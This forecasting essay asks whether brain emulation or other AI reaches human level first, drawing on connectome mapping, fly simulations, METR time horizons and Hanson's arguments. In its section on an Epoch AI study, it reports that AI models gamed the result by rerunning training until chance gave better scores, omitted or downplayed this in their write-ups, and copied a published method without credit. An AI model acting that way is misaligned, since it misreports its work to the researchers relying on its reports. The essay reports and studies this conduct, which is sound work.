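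The scale of a human brain scan also poses difficulties. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calculates that a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Schons puts the world's total digital storage at tens to hundreds of zettabytes, so the images would need heavy compression during scanning.

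Tracing costs have to fall even further than imaging costs. Tracing a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000, and at that rate tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron. Schons expects software to take over nearly all the correction work within several years. If it does, a first human connectome would still cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage, and later ones would cost tens of billions.

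### Dates from the 2025 and 2026 estimates

Schons's optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. The conservative estimate adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which puts the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Costs could easily be ten times higher.

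Schons's estimate of the late 2040s depends on several conditions. Funders have to be generous at each intermediate stage, and nothing major can go wrong. Researchers also have to first emulate the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, which Schons thinks would take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that money arrives late, every later stage is delayed. The late 2040s are therefore close to the earliest plausible date, and a forecaster who uses them as a median has misread the estimate.

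The estimated time between mouse and human emulation is a simple extrapolation. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Costs would take about 20 years to fall a thousandfold if they halve every two years, as in Moore's law, but might take less than ten if they fall as quickly as the cost of DNA sequencing did. The optimistic dates put human emulation about 13 years after mouse emulation. That is consistent with Moore's law if the human project can also spend tens of times as much as the mouse project, since costs then need to fall only by a few tens of times.

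A less visible assumption is that researchers can obtain the information that anatomy lacks and recordings of living brains provide. Schons writes that, on current trends, recording every neuron in a mouse is decades away, and doing so in a human could take centuries or prove impossible. The estimated date for human emulation therefore depends on software that learns to predict how neurons behave from a scan alone, using small samples for which scientists have both a scan and a recording. Some evidence is encouraging, such as a 2021 finding that the size of a synapse in a mouse's cortex predicts its strength. But Schons calls the wider approach "speculative and unproven" and says that it might fail entirely. If it does, there is no obvious reason to expect a human emulation this century.

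Schons's range and Sandberg's agree fairly well. Interpolating between the published figures for Sandberg's model gives roughly 15% of successful runs reaching emulation by the late 2040s, which is consistent with Schons calling that date optimistic. The middle half reach it between 2053 and 2080, mostly within the range Schons calls conservative. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also described human emulation as probably "a few decades away". This agreement shouldn't add much confidence, because the sources overlap. Zanichelli and colleagues thank Sandberg among the experts who helped them, Schons led their project, and the Allen Institute's article reports on the same work and quotes one of its authors.

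Schons expects the first models to combine data from many individuals, because no single brain will yield enough, and says the estimates do not cover someone's memories and personality. It is hard to say how many more years copying a particular person would take. The wiring that stores a person's memories has to come from that person's brain, though many of the rules by which neurons work might come from other brains.

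### The missing rules for learning

Learning is probably the largest unknown in all these estimates. A brain is always changing, and neuroscientists know less about the rules behind the slower changes. They have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Over seconds, a busy synapse becomes temporarily stronger or weaker. Over minutes and hours, some of those changes become lasting, which is a large part of how people form memories. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

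The slow rules are hard to discover because researchers cannot yet watch them operate. Seeing a synapse's full structure requires preserving the tissue, so researchers get only one image of each synapse and cannot track how it changes. They can watch neurons for longer in a dish, but they usually stimulate them in artificial patterns, and a rule that fits those patterns may not hold during normal brain activity. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs also affect what people learn and remember, so an accurate rule may have to include much of the chemistry inside the cell.

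Small errors matter more in the slow rules than in the fast equations. A model that strengthens each active synapse slightly too much might behave correctly for a minute, but the errors would build up as it learned, and after a simulated month it could be confused or have a different personality. An emulation with no slow rules would avoid that drift but could not form lasting memories. Neither would likely count as the functioning, lasting and sane person that the Metaculus question requires.

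How much work it would take to find the rules is also unclear. One approach is to grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them in a known way, wait, and then preserve them to see what has changed. At $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million, which is small compared with the price of a scan, and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. The number needed depends on how much the rules differ between types of neuron and between chemical conditions, which nobody knows yet.

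The published estimates treat learning in quite different ways:

- The 2008 roadmap allows for the computing power to track slow changes, particularly at levels 6 and 7. It does not estimate how long scientists would take to find the rules.
- In Sandberg's model, learning is part of the single delay for neuroscience. If the rules turn out to need the full detail of a cell's proteins, hardware becomes a problem as well, because the model makes emulation unlikely at roughly that level.
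- Zanichelli and colleagues require "full dynamic plasticity", including the growth and loss of connections, before they will call something even a minimal brain emulation. But they give the subject only brief treatment, and their hardware estimates for a human brain leave long-term changes out.
- Schons's definition of a faithful emulation also includes learning. In the $100 million budget for an insect-sized brain, though, the line for growing and pruning connections has a question mark and the words "highly uncertain - no guess". So does the line for the brain's chemical signalling systems.

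Schons's definition includes learning, but the budget has no figure for the extra experiments that learning would probably require, so the objection that the dates are for a brain that cannot learn is only partly right. If those experiments prove long or expensive, researchers could reach the late 2040s with a model that has the right wiring and the right fast responses but cannot form lasting memories.

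### What a model built on guesses can show

Sandberg acknowledges that the model is "a convolution of given prior distributions, in this case the author's own guesses". Running it 100,000 times reduces random error but doesn't make the guesses more accurate. The model gave a 2.4% probability of arrival before 2040. Chance alone would shift that figure by only about 0.05 percentage points, but using a different set of historical computer prices raised it to 10%.

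Such a model is still useful for finding out which guesses matter. A critic who doubts the $1 billion limit or the ten-year scan can change it and see how far the dates move, which a bare forecast of 2064 would not allow. Zanichelli and colleagues offer a similar tool for costs, a public budget calculator for brain emulation projects. But this method tests only the quantities a model includes. Sandberg's model omits the price of the scan and the limits on memory, and changing its other inputs would not have revealed either omission.

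The results can also go into the formula for which technology comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that the other kind of AI has a hazard of 10% a year from now on, and that the two arrival dates are independent. Splitting Sandberg's main distribution at its published percentiles, and multiplying each piece by the chance that the other kind of AI has not yet arrived, gives emulation about a 4% chance of coming first. The older computing data also give about 4%, because emulation's successes come earlier, which offsets its higher failure rate (51% of runs instead of 20%). With steady exponential growth, the chance is practically zero.

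So the chance that emulation *ever* works differs greatly between the two S-curves but has little effect on which comes first. Delay matters much more. If finding the learning rules, or copying a particular person, made every date in Sandberg's distribution ten years later, the 4% would fall to about 1.5%.

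## Measured progress on the two routes

Sandberg and Schons base their dates for human emulation on guesses about how fast each part of the work will go. One way to check these guesses is to look at which brains people have already mapped, recorded and simulated, and how much human work other AI systems can already do. Progress on the two routes can't be measured in the same unit, but they have advanced at vastly different rates.

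### Mapping and simulating the worm

White and colleagues published the first connectome of an animal in 1986, after 15 years of work. It mapped the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the team's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the job, so people traced the neurons across printed images with coloured pens. The map combined sections from five worms. Researchers have since made about ten more maps from individual animals.

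After forty years, nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons drive the body without receiving any signals back. In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, the simulated neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the body senses, which feeds back into the neurons. The model wriggles forward in a realistic zigzag and combines simple sensory cues. A real worm does much more, including learning which smells go with food, changing its search pattern when food disappears, and sleeping. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models of several animals' brains on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all ten.

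The delay occurred partly because a wiring diagram isn't enough to predict where signals go. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while imaging the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The tools also came late. Scientists first controlled a worm's neurons with light in 2005, and following individual cells inside a squirming animal is still hard.

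The forecast depends partly on which of these problems matters more. If the main problem was the tools, it may not take 40 years to get from a map to a model for later animals. If the wiring leaves out too much, the same problem will recur on a larger scale with every later animal. Research on the fruit fly gives some support to both views.

### The fruit fly

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2024, *Nature* published a complete map of one female's brain and, in the same issue, the first working simulation of the whole fly brain, which Shiu and colleagues based on that map.

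In Shiu's simple model, each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if its charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model to the neurons that control feeding. The model also reproduced the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Because the model has so little detail, these results are good evidence that wiring alone carries much of the information behind simple reflexes. They are weaker evidence about anything that depends on learning, hunger or mood, which the model mostly leaves out.

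Newer maps cover more than the brain. Berg and colleagues have mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a fly's entire nervous system that traces how the system interacts with the rest of the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). Earlier maps left out those links, which a simulated brain needs to control a simulated body.

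### Mice, humans and the cost of a neuron

Researchers have mapped only samples of brains larger than the fly's. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It has nearly as many neurons as a whole fly brain but is only about 0.2% of the mouse brain. Projects now under way aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

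| Animal | Neurons | Share of brain mapped | Best live recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Scans complete, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | Tiny areas, in patients |

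The neuron counts come from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report.

Mapping has become much cheaper. In 2025 prices, the 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100. Faster microscopes helped, and so did software that traces neurons with less human labour. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so a rodent neuron still costs about $1,000 to trace.

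### The gap in recording live activity

Progress in recording neural activity has been slower where it matters most. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Calcium imaging, the method that covers the most cells, uses a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. It usually takes 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch the individual spikes of many neurons. Sessions last minutes or hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still. In one of the best worm datasets, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in about 60 moving animals, for 16 minutes each.

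Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data such recordings capture per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. This growth may not last, because recordings must be made through living tissue without damaging it, and physics may limit how many neurons can be recorded at once. A dead brain can be sliced and imaged over years, so they expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before recordings do. Emulating a large brain would then depend on predicting its activity from a scan, and the data needed to learn this are scarce even for small animals. Researchers rarely have a map and a recording from the same individual, and the maps often show too little of the chemistry.

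Researchers can also model neural activity from recordings alone, without mapping the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. These networks reproduce the pattern of activity but not its causes, so they are simulations rather than emulations.

### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

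On 8 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust builds up, and then eats. Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" on the company's behalf in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*.

The company gave a more careful description two days later. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) sets out a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

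1. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in a simulated brain.
2. The simulated brain works out which other neurons fire. This is the 2024 model by Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering.
3. Software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into simple instructions, such as to turn or speed up.
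4. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate the movements of real flies, turn each instruction into motion in the body's 87 joints. The new position changes what the fly senses.

The second step uses a real fly's wiring, but most of the rest was added. The body comes from an existing software package based on an X-ray scan of another fly, and nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon uses only a few of them, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The simulated fly also has a visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does.

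Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement contains no list of the behaviours or explanation of how they were scored, and the figure doesn't appear in the technical account. A forecaster can't use the figure without knowing what it is a percentage of.

Critics responded within weeks. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly body. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The training used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The hybrid, which they called a "digital sphinx", learned to walk. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring.

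Several neuroscientists discuss the result in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might make the fly body walk if connected the same way, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its model does better. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that others should run the control experiment the sphinx suggests, swapping in a randomly connected brain to see whether it produces the same behaviour. The article reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes training by imitation. The criticism holds either way, because a trained component produces the walk.

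The sphinx casts less doubt on how the fly chooses what to do. Shiu's model linked sugar to feeding, and dust on the antennae to grooming, before anyone gave it a body or a trained controller. If Eon shuffled the connections and the fly no longer stopped to groom when dusty, that would be good evidence that the wiring helps determine what the fly does, but Eon's account describes no such test.

One better reason to reject the word "upload" is that the model has no rules for changing its connections, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. The model also largely lacks hunger, arousal and hormones. The demonstration did not test whether it behaves like the particular fly whose brain was mapped, rather than flies in general. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied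 model.

Whether Eon's fly counts as an emulation depends on which requirements one uses. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Shiu co-wrote, sets a minimum that includes neurons divided into compartments and connections that grow and disappear. The fly has neither. The project's website gives an easier minimum, which allows simple neurons and omits changing connections, and the fly comes much closer to meeting it. The website also discloses that Shiu owns shares in Eon. The demonstration combined parts that other groups had already published and added no new data about brains, so it gives little reason to expect human emulation sooner.

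### Stanford's digital twin

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to scan roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) calls the planned model a digital twin of the human brain. The data would average about 140 hours per person, or nine days of waking life. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

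Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a method quite different from brain emulation, despite the project's name. Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, and describe what they remember. One scanner will measure blood flow at a scale of about a millimetre, and wearable sensors will record the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, millisecond by millisecond. A network will then learn to predict these signals and the volunteers' behaviour.

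None of this shows which neuron connects to which. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds about 16,000 neurons, and the scanner records a single signal that combines their activity. The project trains its model across several people, so the model will not be a copy of any one of them. It could predict very well how a brain responds to a film while working in an entirely different way, much as a language model can imitate a diarist's writing.

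The Stanford team hopes to recover more detail than its instruments measure. It proposes that a model forced to match rich behaviour and recordings that are precise in both space and time will infer finer activity, at a resolution "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". The project will test this hypothesis. Even if it is right, the model may not show how the brain is wired, because many different wirings could produce the same activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists also disagree about whether models of this kind will explain how brains work at all. For a forecast of brain emulation, the project counts as progress in predicting what brains do, which could help to check a future emulation but does not supply the parts for one.

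### How long a task AI can complete

The most widely cited measure of progress in other AI is the time horizon. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates it by giving the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to models. It measures each task's difficulty by how long people take, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The horizon is the task length at which the chance is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

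From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it has since doubled about every 3.6 months. The leading horizon was roughly one hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. On coding and optimisation, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

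Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, and few long ones remained to show where it would fail. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the leading horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low. The November estimate of 27 hours is only slightly above the January prediction, though it comes from harder tasks.

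The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. METR originally treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more able people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

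A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth therefore represents less progress than it appeared to. Recent growth is less affected, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling above 30 minutes.

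The larger uncertainty is how AI will do on tasks without checkable answers. A computer can test whether code runs, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, but it can't easily test whether a research direction is wise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts to measure judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on work that is hard to score, but no one has a doubling time for it.

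### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of that name passed on 41.3%. The three other models in the comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, so slightly more than half of the rise came with a single release.

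Scoring well on an index of whole projects is harder than on a list of short questions, because one bad mistake can spoil a project. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore strong evidence that agents now finish varied work that clients would accept. But the index is a limited guide to human-level AI. It leaves out in-person work, and most jobs involve more than separate projects with written briefs, so an agent could score 100% and still be unable to run a team or hold a job for a year.

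### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something closer to original science. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that improved on a strong older method. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

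On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and over equal training time the legitimate part of the technique achieved only 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

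By the time Epoch published, there were newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original. So the models struggled not only to come up with the idea but also to carry it out after it had been published.

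This is a single task, and Owen and Bye note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. It still shows why a 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everything a researcher does in 27 hours. Engineering toward a clear goal with an automatic test is very different from deciding which idea to spend the next thousand hours of computing on.

### Comparing the two records

| | Brain emulation | De novo AI |
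|---|---|---|
| Units | Neurons mapped, recorded or simulated | Length of tasks; share of paid projects done to a professional standard |
| Pace | Largest complete map doubled every 4.3 years on average, 1986–2024 | Task length doubles every 3.6 months |
| Money | About $100 million, by Schons's estimate, for an insect-sized emulation | Far more than $1 billion on data centres at each of the largest companies |
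| Distance left | 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly, as well as live recordings and learning | Judgment, invention and other work that is hard to check |

The pace for brain maps is based on the 38 years in which the largest complete connectome grew from 300 neurons to 140,000. A doubling of neurons and a doubling of task length are different achievements, and nobody knows how many of either are still needed to reach human level, so comparing the two paces directly doesn't show that one route is 14 times faster.

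Brain emulation has progressed more slowly partly because it has had less money and fewer people, and partly because the problem is hard. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. A large investment could therefore change the pace of emulation in a way that one more investment in language models could not.

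Partial success is also less useful in brain emulation than in other kinds of AI. A system that can do 41% of freelance projects is already useful and earns money that pays for the next system. Mapping the same share of a human brain would probably not produce a working mind. Emulation could therefore look far from human level until quite late, even if the work were going well, which is a reason to judge it by scans and recordings rather than by how clever the simulated animals seem.

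### What happens if the trends continue

If the largest complete map kept doubling every 4.3 years, it would reach the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in about 2106. Extrapolating from cost gives a similar date. The price per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 in 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall from today's $1,000 for a rodent neuron to one cent. That would happen around 2113 at the same rate, or by about 2060 if the price halved every two years, as computing costs did under Moore's law.

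These dates depend on straight-line extrapolations, each from only two data points that involve different animals. Even so, a first human emulation in the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date, would require progress several times faster than the average since 1986. That could happen, since tracing software has improved quickly, but it would be a departure from the trend. Extrapolating from brain maps also predicts only when a human brain will be mapped. An emulation could come much later, since the worm was mapped 40 years ago and still hasn't been fully emulated.

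The same exercise for other AI gives much earlier dates. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Going from today's 27-hour horizon to 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings. That would take until the autumn of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or until the middle of 2030 at the older pace of seven months. If today's horizon is really 2.3 times shorter, the first date would be only about four months later.

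The pace could also rise again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there have recently advanced about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study attributes most of that acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. A curve fitted to past data would not predict further acceleration of this kind, or a slowdown if money or computing ran short.

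Models could complete year-long software projects with clear tests half the time and still choose poor research questions, so a date for year-long tasks is not a date for human-level AI. Measurement may fail before models reach tasks that long, because someone has to know how long a person takes, and few people will spend a year on a task to find out. Percentages such as the Remote Labor Index can't exceed 100%, so a steep rise has to flatten, and the last few projects may be hard for reasons that can't be seen in the first 41%.

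The brain record is most useful for forecasting the order of arrival over the next ten years or so. Going from 0.00007% of a human brain to a working copy would take many visible steps, such as a mouse connectome, factories full of microscopes and an insect emulation that learns. None of these has happened, so emulation's hazard for the next several years should be very close to zero. The hazard for other AI is harder to estimate from its record, and the forecast depends heavily on it. With a yearly hazard of 10% for other AI, Sandberg's dates gave emulation about a 4% chance of coming first. That chance falls to about 0.7% for someone who takes the task-length trend as a reason to use 20% instead. Anyone who suspects that judgment and invention could hold AI back for decades should also give some weight to a much lower hazard, which would raise emulation's chance.

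## Arguments about how progress on one route affects the other

Most of the probabilities so far, including the 4% that follows from Sandberg's dates, rest on the assumption that the two routes advance separately, which may be wrong. Engineers could learn from brain research how to build other kinds of AI, and AI could do much of the work of emulating a brain. Such links would change both the chance that emulation comes first and how closely the two arrival dates move together. The best-known case for emulation depends on these links being weak.

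### Hanson's case for emulation first

Since 1994, the economist Robin Hanson has written about a world in which brain emulations come first. The case for that outcome rests on the claims that people can copy a brain without a theory of intelligence and that other AI is progressing too slowly to reach human level sooner.

On the first claim, Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulation requires knowing how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not why the result works at higher levels. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, quotes a passage from Hanson's book that explains why that knowledge might be enough. The brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical features that carry signals should be largely insulated from everything else in the cell. Ears and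 eyes have this separation, which has allowed engineers to make useful artificial ones.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that the separation is so clean. If the chemistry inside cells matters as well as the wiring, "the road to emulation is much less clear". Part of Mandelbaum's doubt concerns conscious experience, which may depend on what a brain is made of, not only on what its parts do. That matters to anyone who hopes to survive as an upload, but it matters less for the order of arrival, which depends mainly on what the emulation can do.

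Even if the first claim is right, it only shows that emulation is possible. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Hanson allows up to a millennium for scientists to understand brain cells in enough detail. The prediction about which comes first therefore depends on the second claim. In 2012 Hanson extrapolated from AI researchers' estimates of how much progress they had made, and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Hanson later estimated that a typical branch of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. *The Age of Em* accordingly predicts that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway there.

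In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson's estimate was still at least a century and perhaps several. Hanson also argued that an early surprise was unlikely. If human-level AI could come from a single breakthrough at any time, with an average wait of 200 years, its chance of arriving would be 0.5% each year. But most innovation consists of many small improvements, so the arrival date should be less spread out than that, and the chance for the next few years should be even lower. In 2026 Hanson was still presenting the emulation scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk recorded by the Foresight Institute.

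With Sandberg's dates, emulation has about a 65% chance of coming first if the hazard for other AI is 0.5% a year, but only about 4% if the hazard is 10% a year. Someone could therefore agree with everything Hanson says about brains and still think emulation very unlikely to come first.

The evidence since 2016 has gone against the second claim. If a typical branch of AI needed two to four centuries to reach human level, a decade should have covered 2.5–5% of the distance. In just over a year, AI agents went from passing 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to passing 41.3%. That is hard to reconcile with a field that has barely started, although it does not mean that AI is 41% of the way to human level.

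Hanson answered evidence of this kind by pointing out that AI demonstrations also amazed people in the 1960s and the 1990s, and that experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that made each one possible. This was a fair response to AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else, but it is a weaker response to systems that finish varied projects for paying clients. In the same interview, Hanson wanted more work on tracking job automation as a possible measure of AI progress, and paid projects are much closer to that measure than a board game is.

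A forecaster could still argue that judgment and invention are the hard parts, and Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method gives this some support. But Hanson's order would follow only if these abilities held AI back for many decades. That looks unlikely, but even a small chance of it substantially raises the probability that emulation comes first. Someone who gives Hanson's 0.5% hazard a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise uses 10%, would put that probability at about 7% instead of 4%.

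Hanson treats the dates when brain emulation and other kinds of AI reach human level as nearly independent, because neither route needs knowledge from the other. The main thing that helps both is cheaper computing.

### Whether understanding comes before copying

Many people who study emulation now doubt that anyone could copy a brain while knowing so little about how it works. One of them is Randal Koene, the neuroscientist credited with coining the term "whole brain emulation". He said on the podcast *Brain Inspired* that the older view was "a bit naïve" because it assumed that researchers would collect the right data and put it into the right model. Researchers have to test both the data and the model. To check a model of someone's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, they need to know how a human hippocampus works before they can ask whether the model matches that person's.

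Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that anyone who learned enough to emulate a brain would also know enough about its learning algorithms to build AI that works in a similar way. Somebody would presumably do so before the emulation was ready, because brain-inspired AI is easier to build. It doesn't need a scan or anyone's memories, and engineers can use artificial components in place of the parts they don't understand.

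The argument depends on how hard it is to get a brain model right by measuring its cells alone. Byrnes gives several examples:

- During suckling, certain neurons in a mother's brain fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to study, but it took decades to build a model of individual cells that reproduced the pulses. The 2008 model that succeeded has chemicals coming out of the dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.
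- An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid it. A 2015 study found chemical changes in the relevant neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for three to eight hours. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would get data that made no sense.
- Biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the thirty or so neurons that control a crustacean's stomach. After decades of recordings and computer modelling, they still can't fully explain how the circuit works.

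A model of a brain circuit that leaves something out fails to match the animal, and the mismatch does not show what is missing. Someone who knows what the circuit is for can work out what to look for and what is safe to ignore. Byrnes therefore expects a successful emulation to consist of learning algorithms that programmers can understand, filled in with data from one person's brain. Even without the data, those algorithms would already be a design for brain-inspired AI.

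Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, reached a similar conclusion in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). He accepts Hanson's first claim, that emulation needs no deep theoretical breakthrough, but still expects work on emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produces even a crude emulation, which would be a distorted, roughly human mind. A faithful copy of a particular person would come last. Emulation could therefore lose to AI that uses its partial results, even if Hanson is right that copying needs little theory.

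One objection is that checking a model does not always require understanding it. A programmer can test a copy of a program without knowing how it works, by giving the copy and the original the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Neuroscientists could similarly compare a simulated neuron with recordings of a real one. Shiu's fly model gives this some support, since it reproduced feeding and grooming circuits mainly from the wiring. But this method needs a great many recordings, and for human brains those may never exist. Without them, researchers would have to know what each part is supposed to do.

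Researchers working on brain emulation could use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain, by training the unknown parts of a model until the whole model behaves correctly. That would require less neuroscience. But the trained parts might do the same job as the originals in a different way, and the more trained parts a model has, the less it is a copy of any particular person's brain. Such a system might reach human level as another kind of AI rather than as a brain emulation.

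A stronger objection is that nobody can be sure they have understood a brain until they have built a whole one. Neuroscientists might have plausible theories of many regions and still not know whether the theories work together. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *The litmus test for whether we have actually understood the brain* presents building a brain as the test. If so, understanding might come at about the same time as emulation, leaving little time to use that understanding before emulation arrives.

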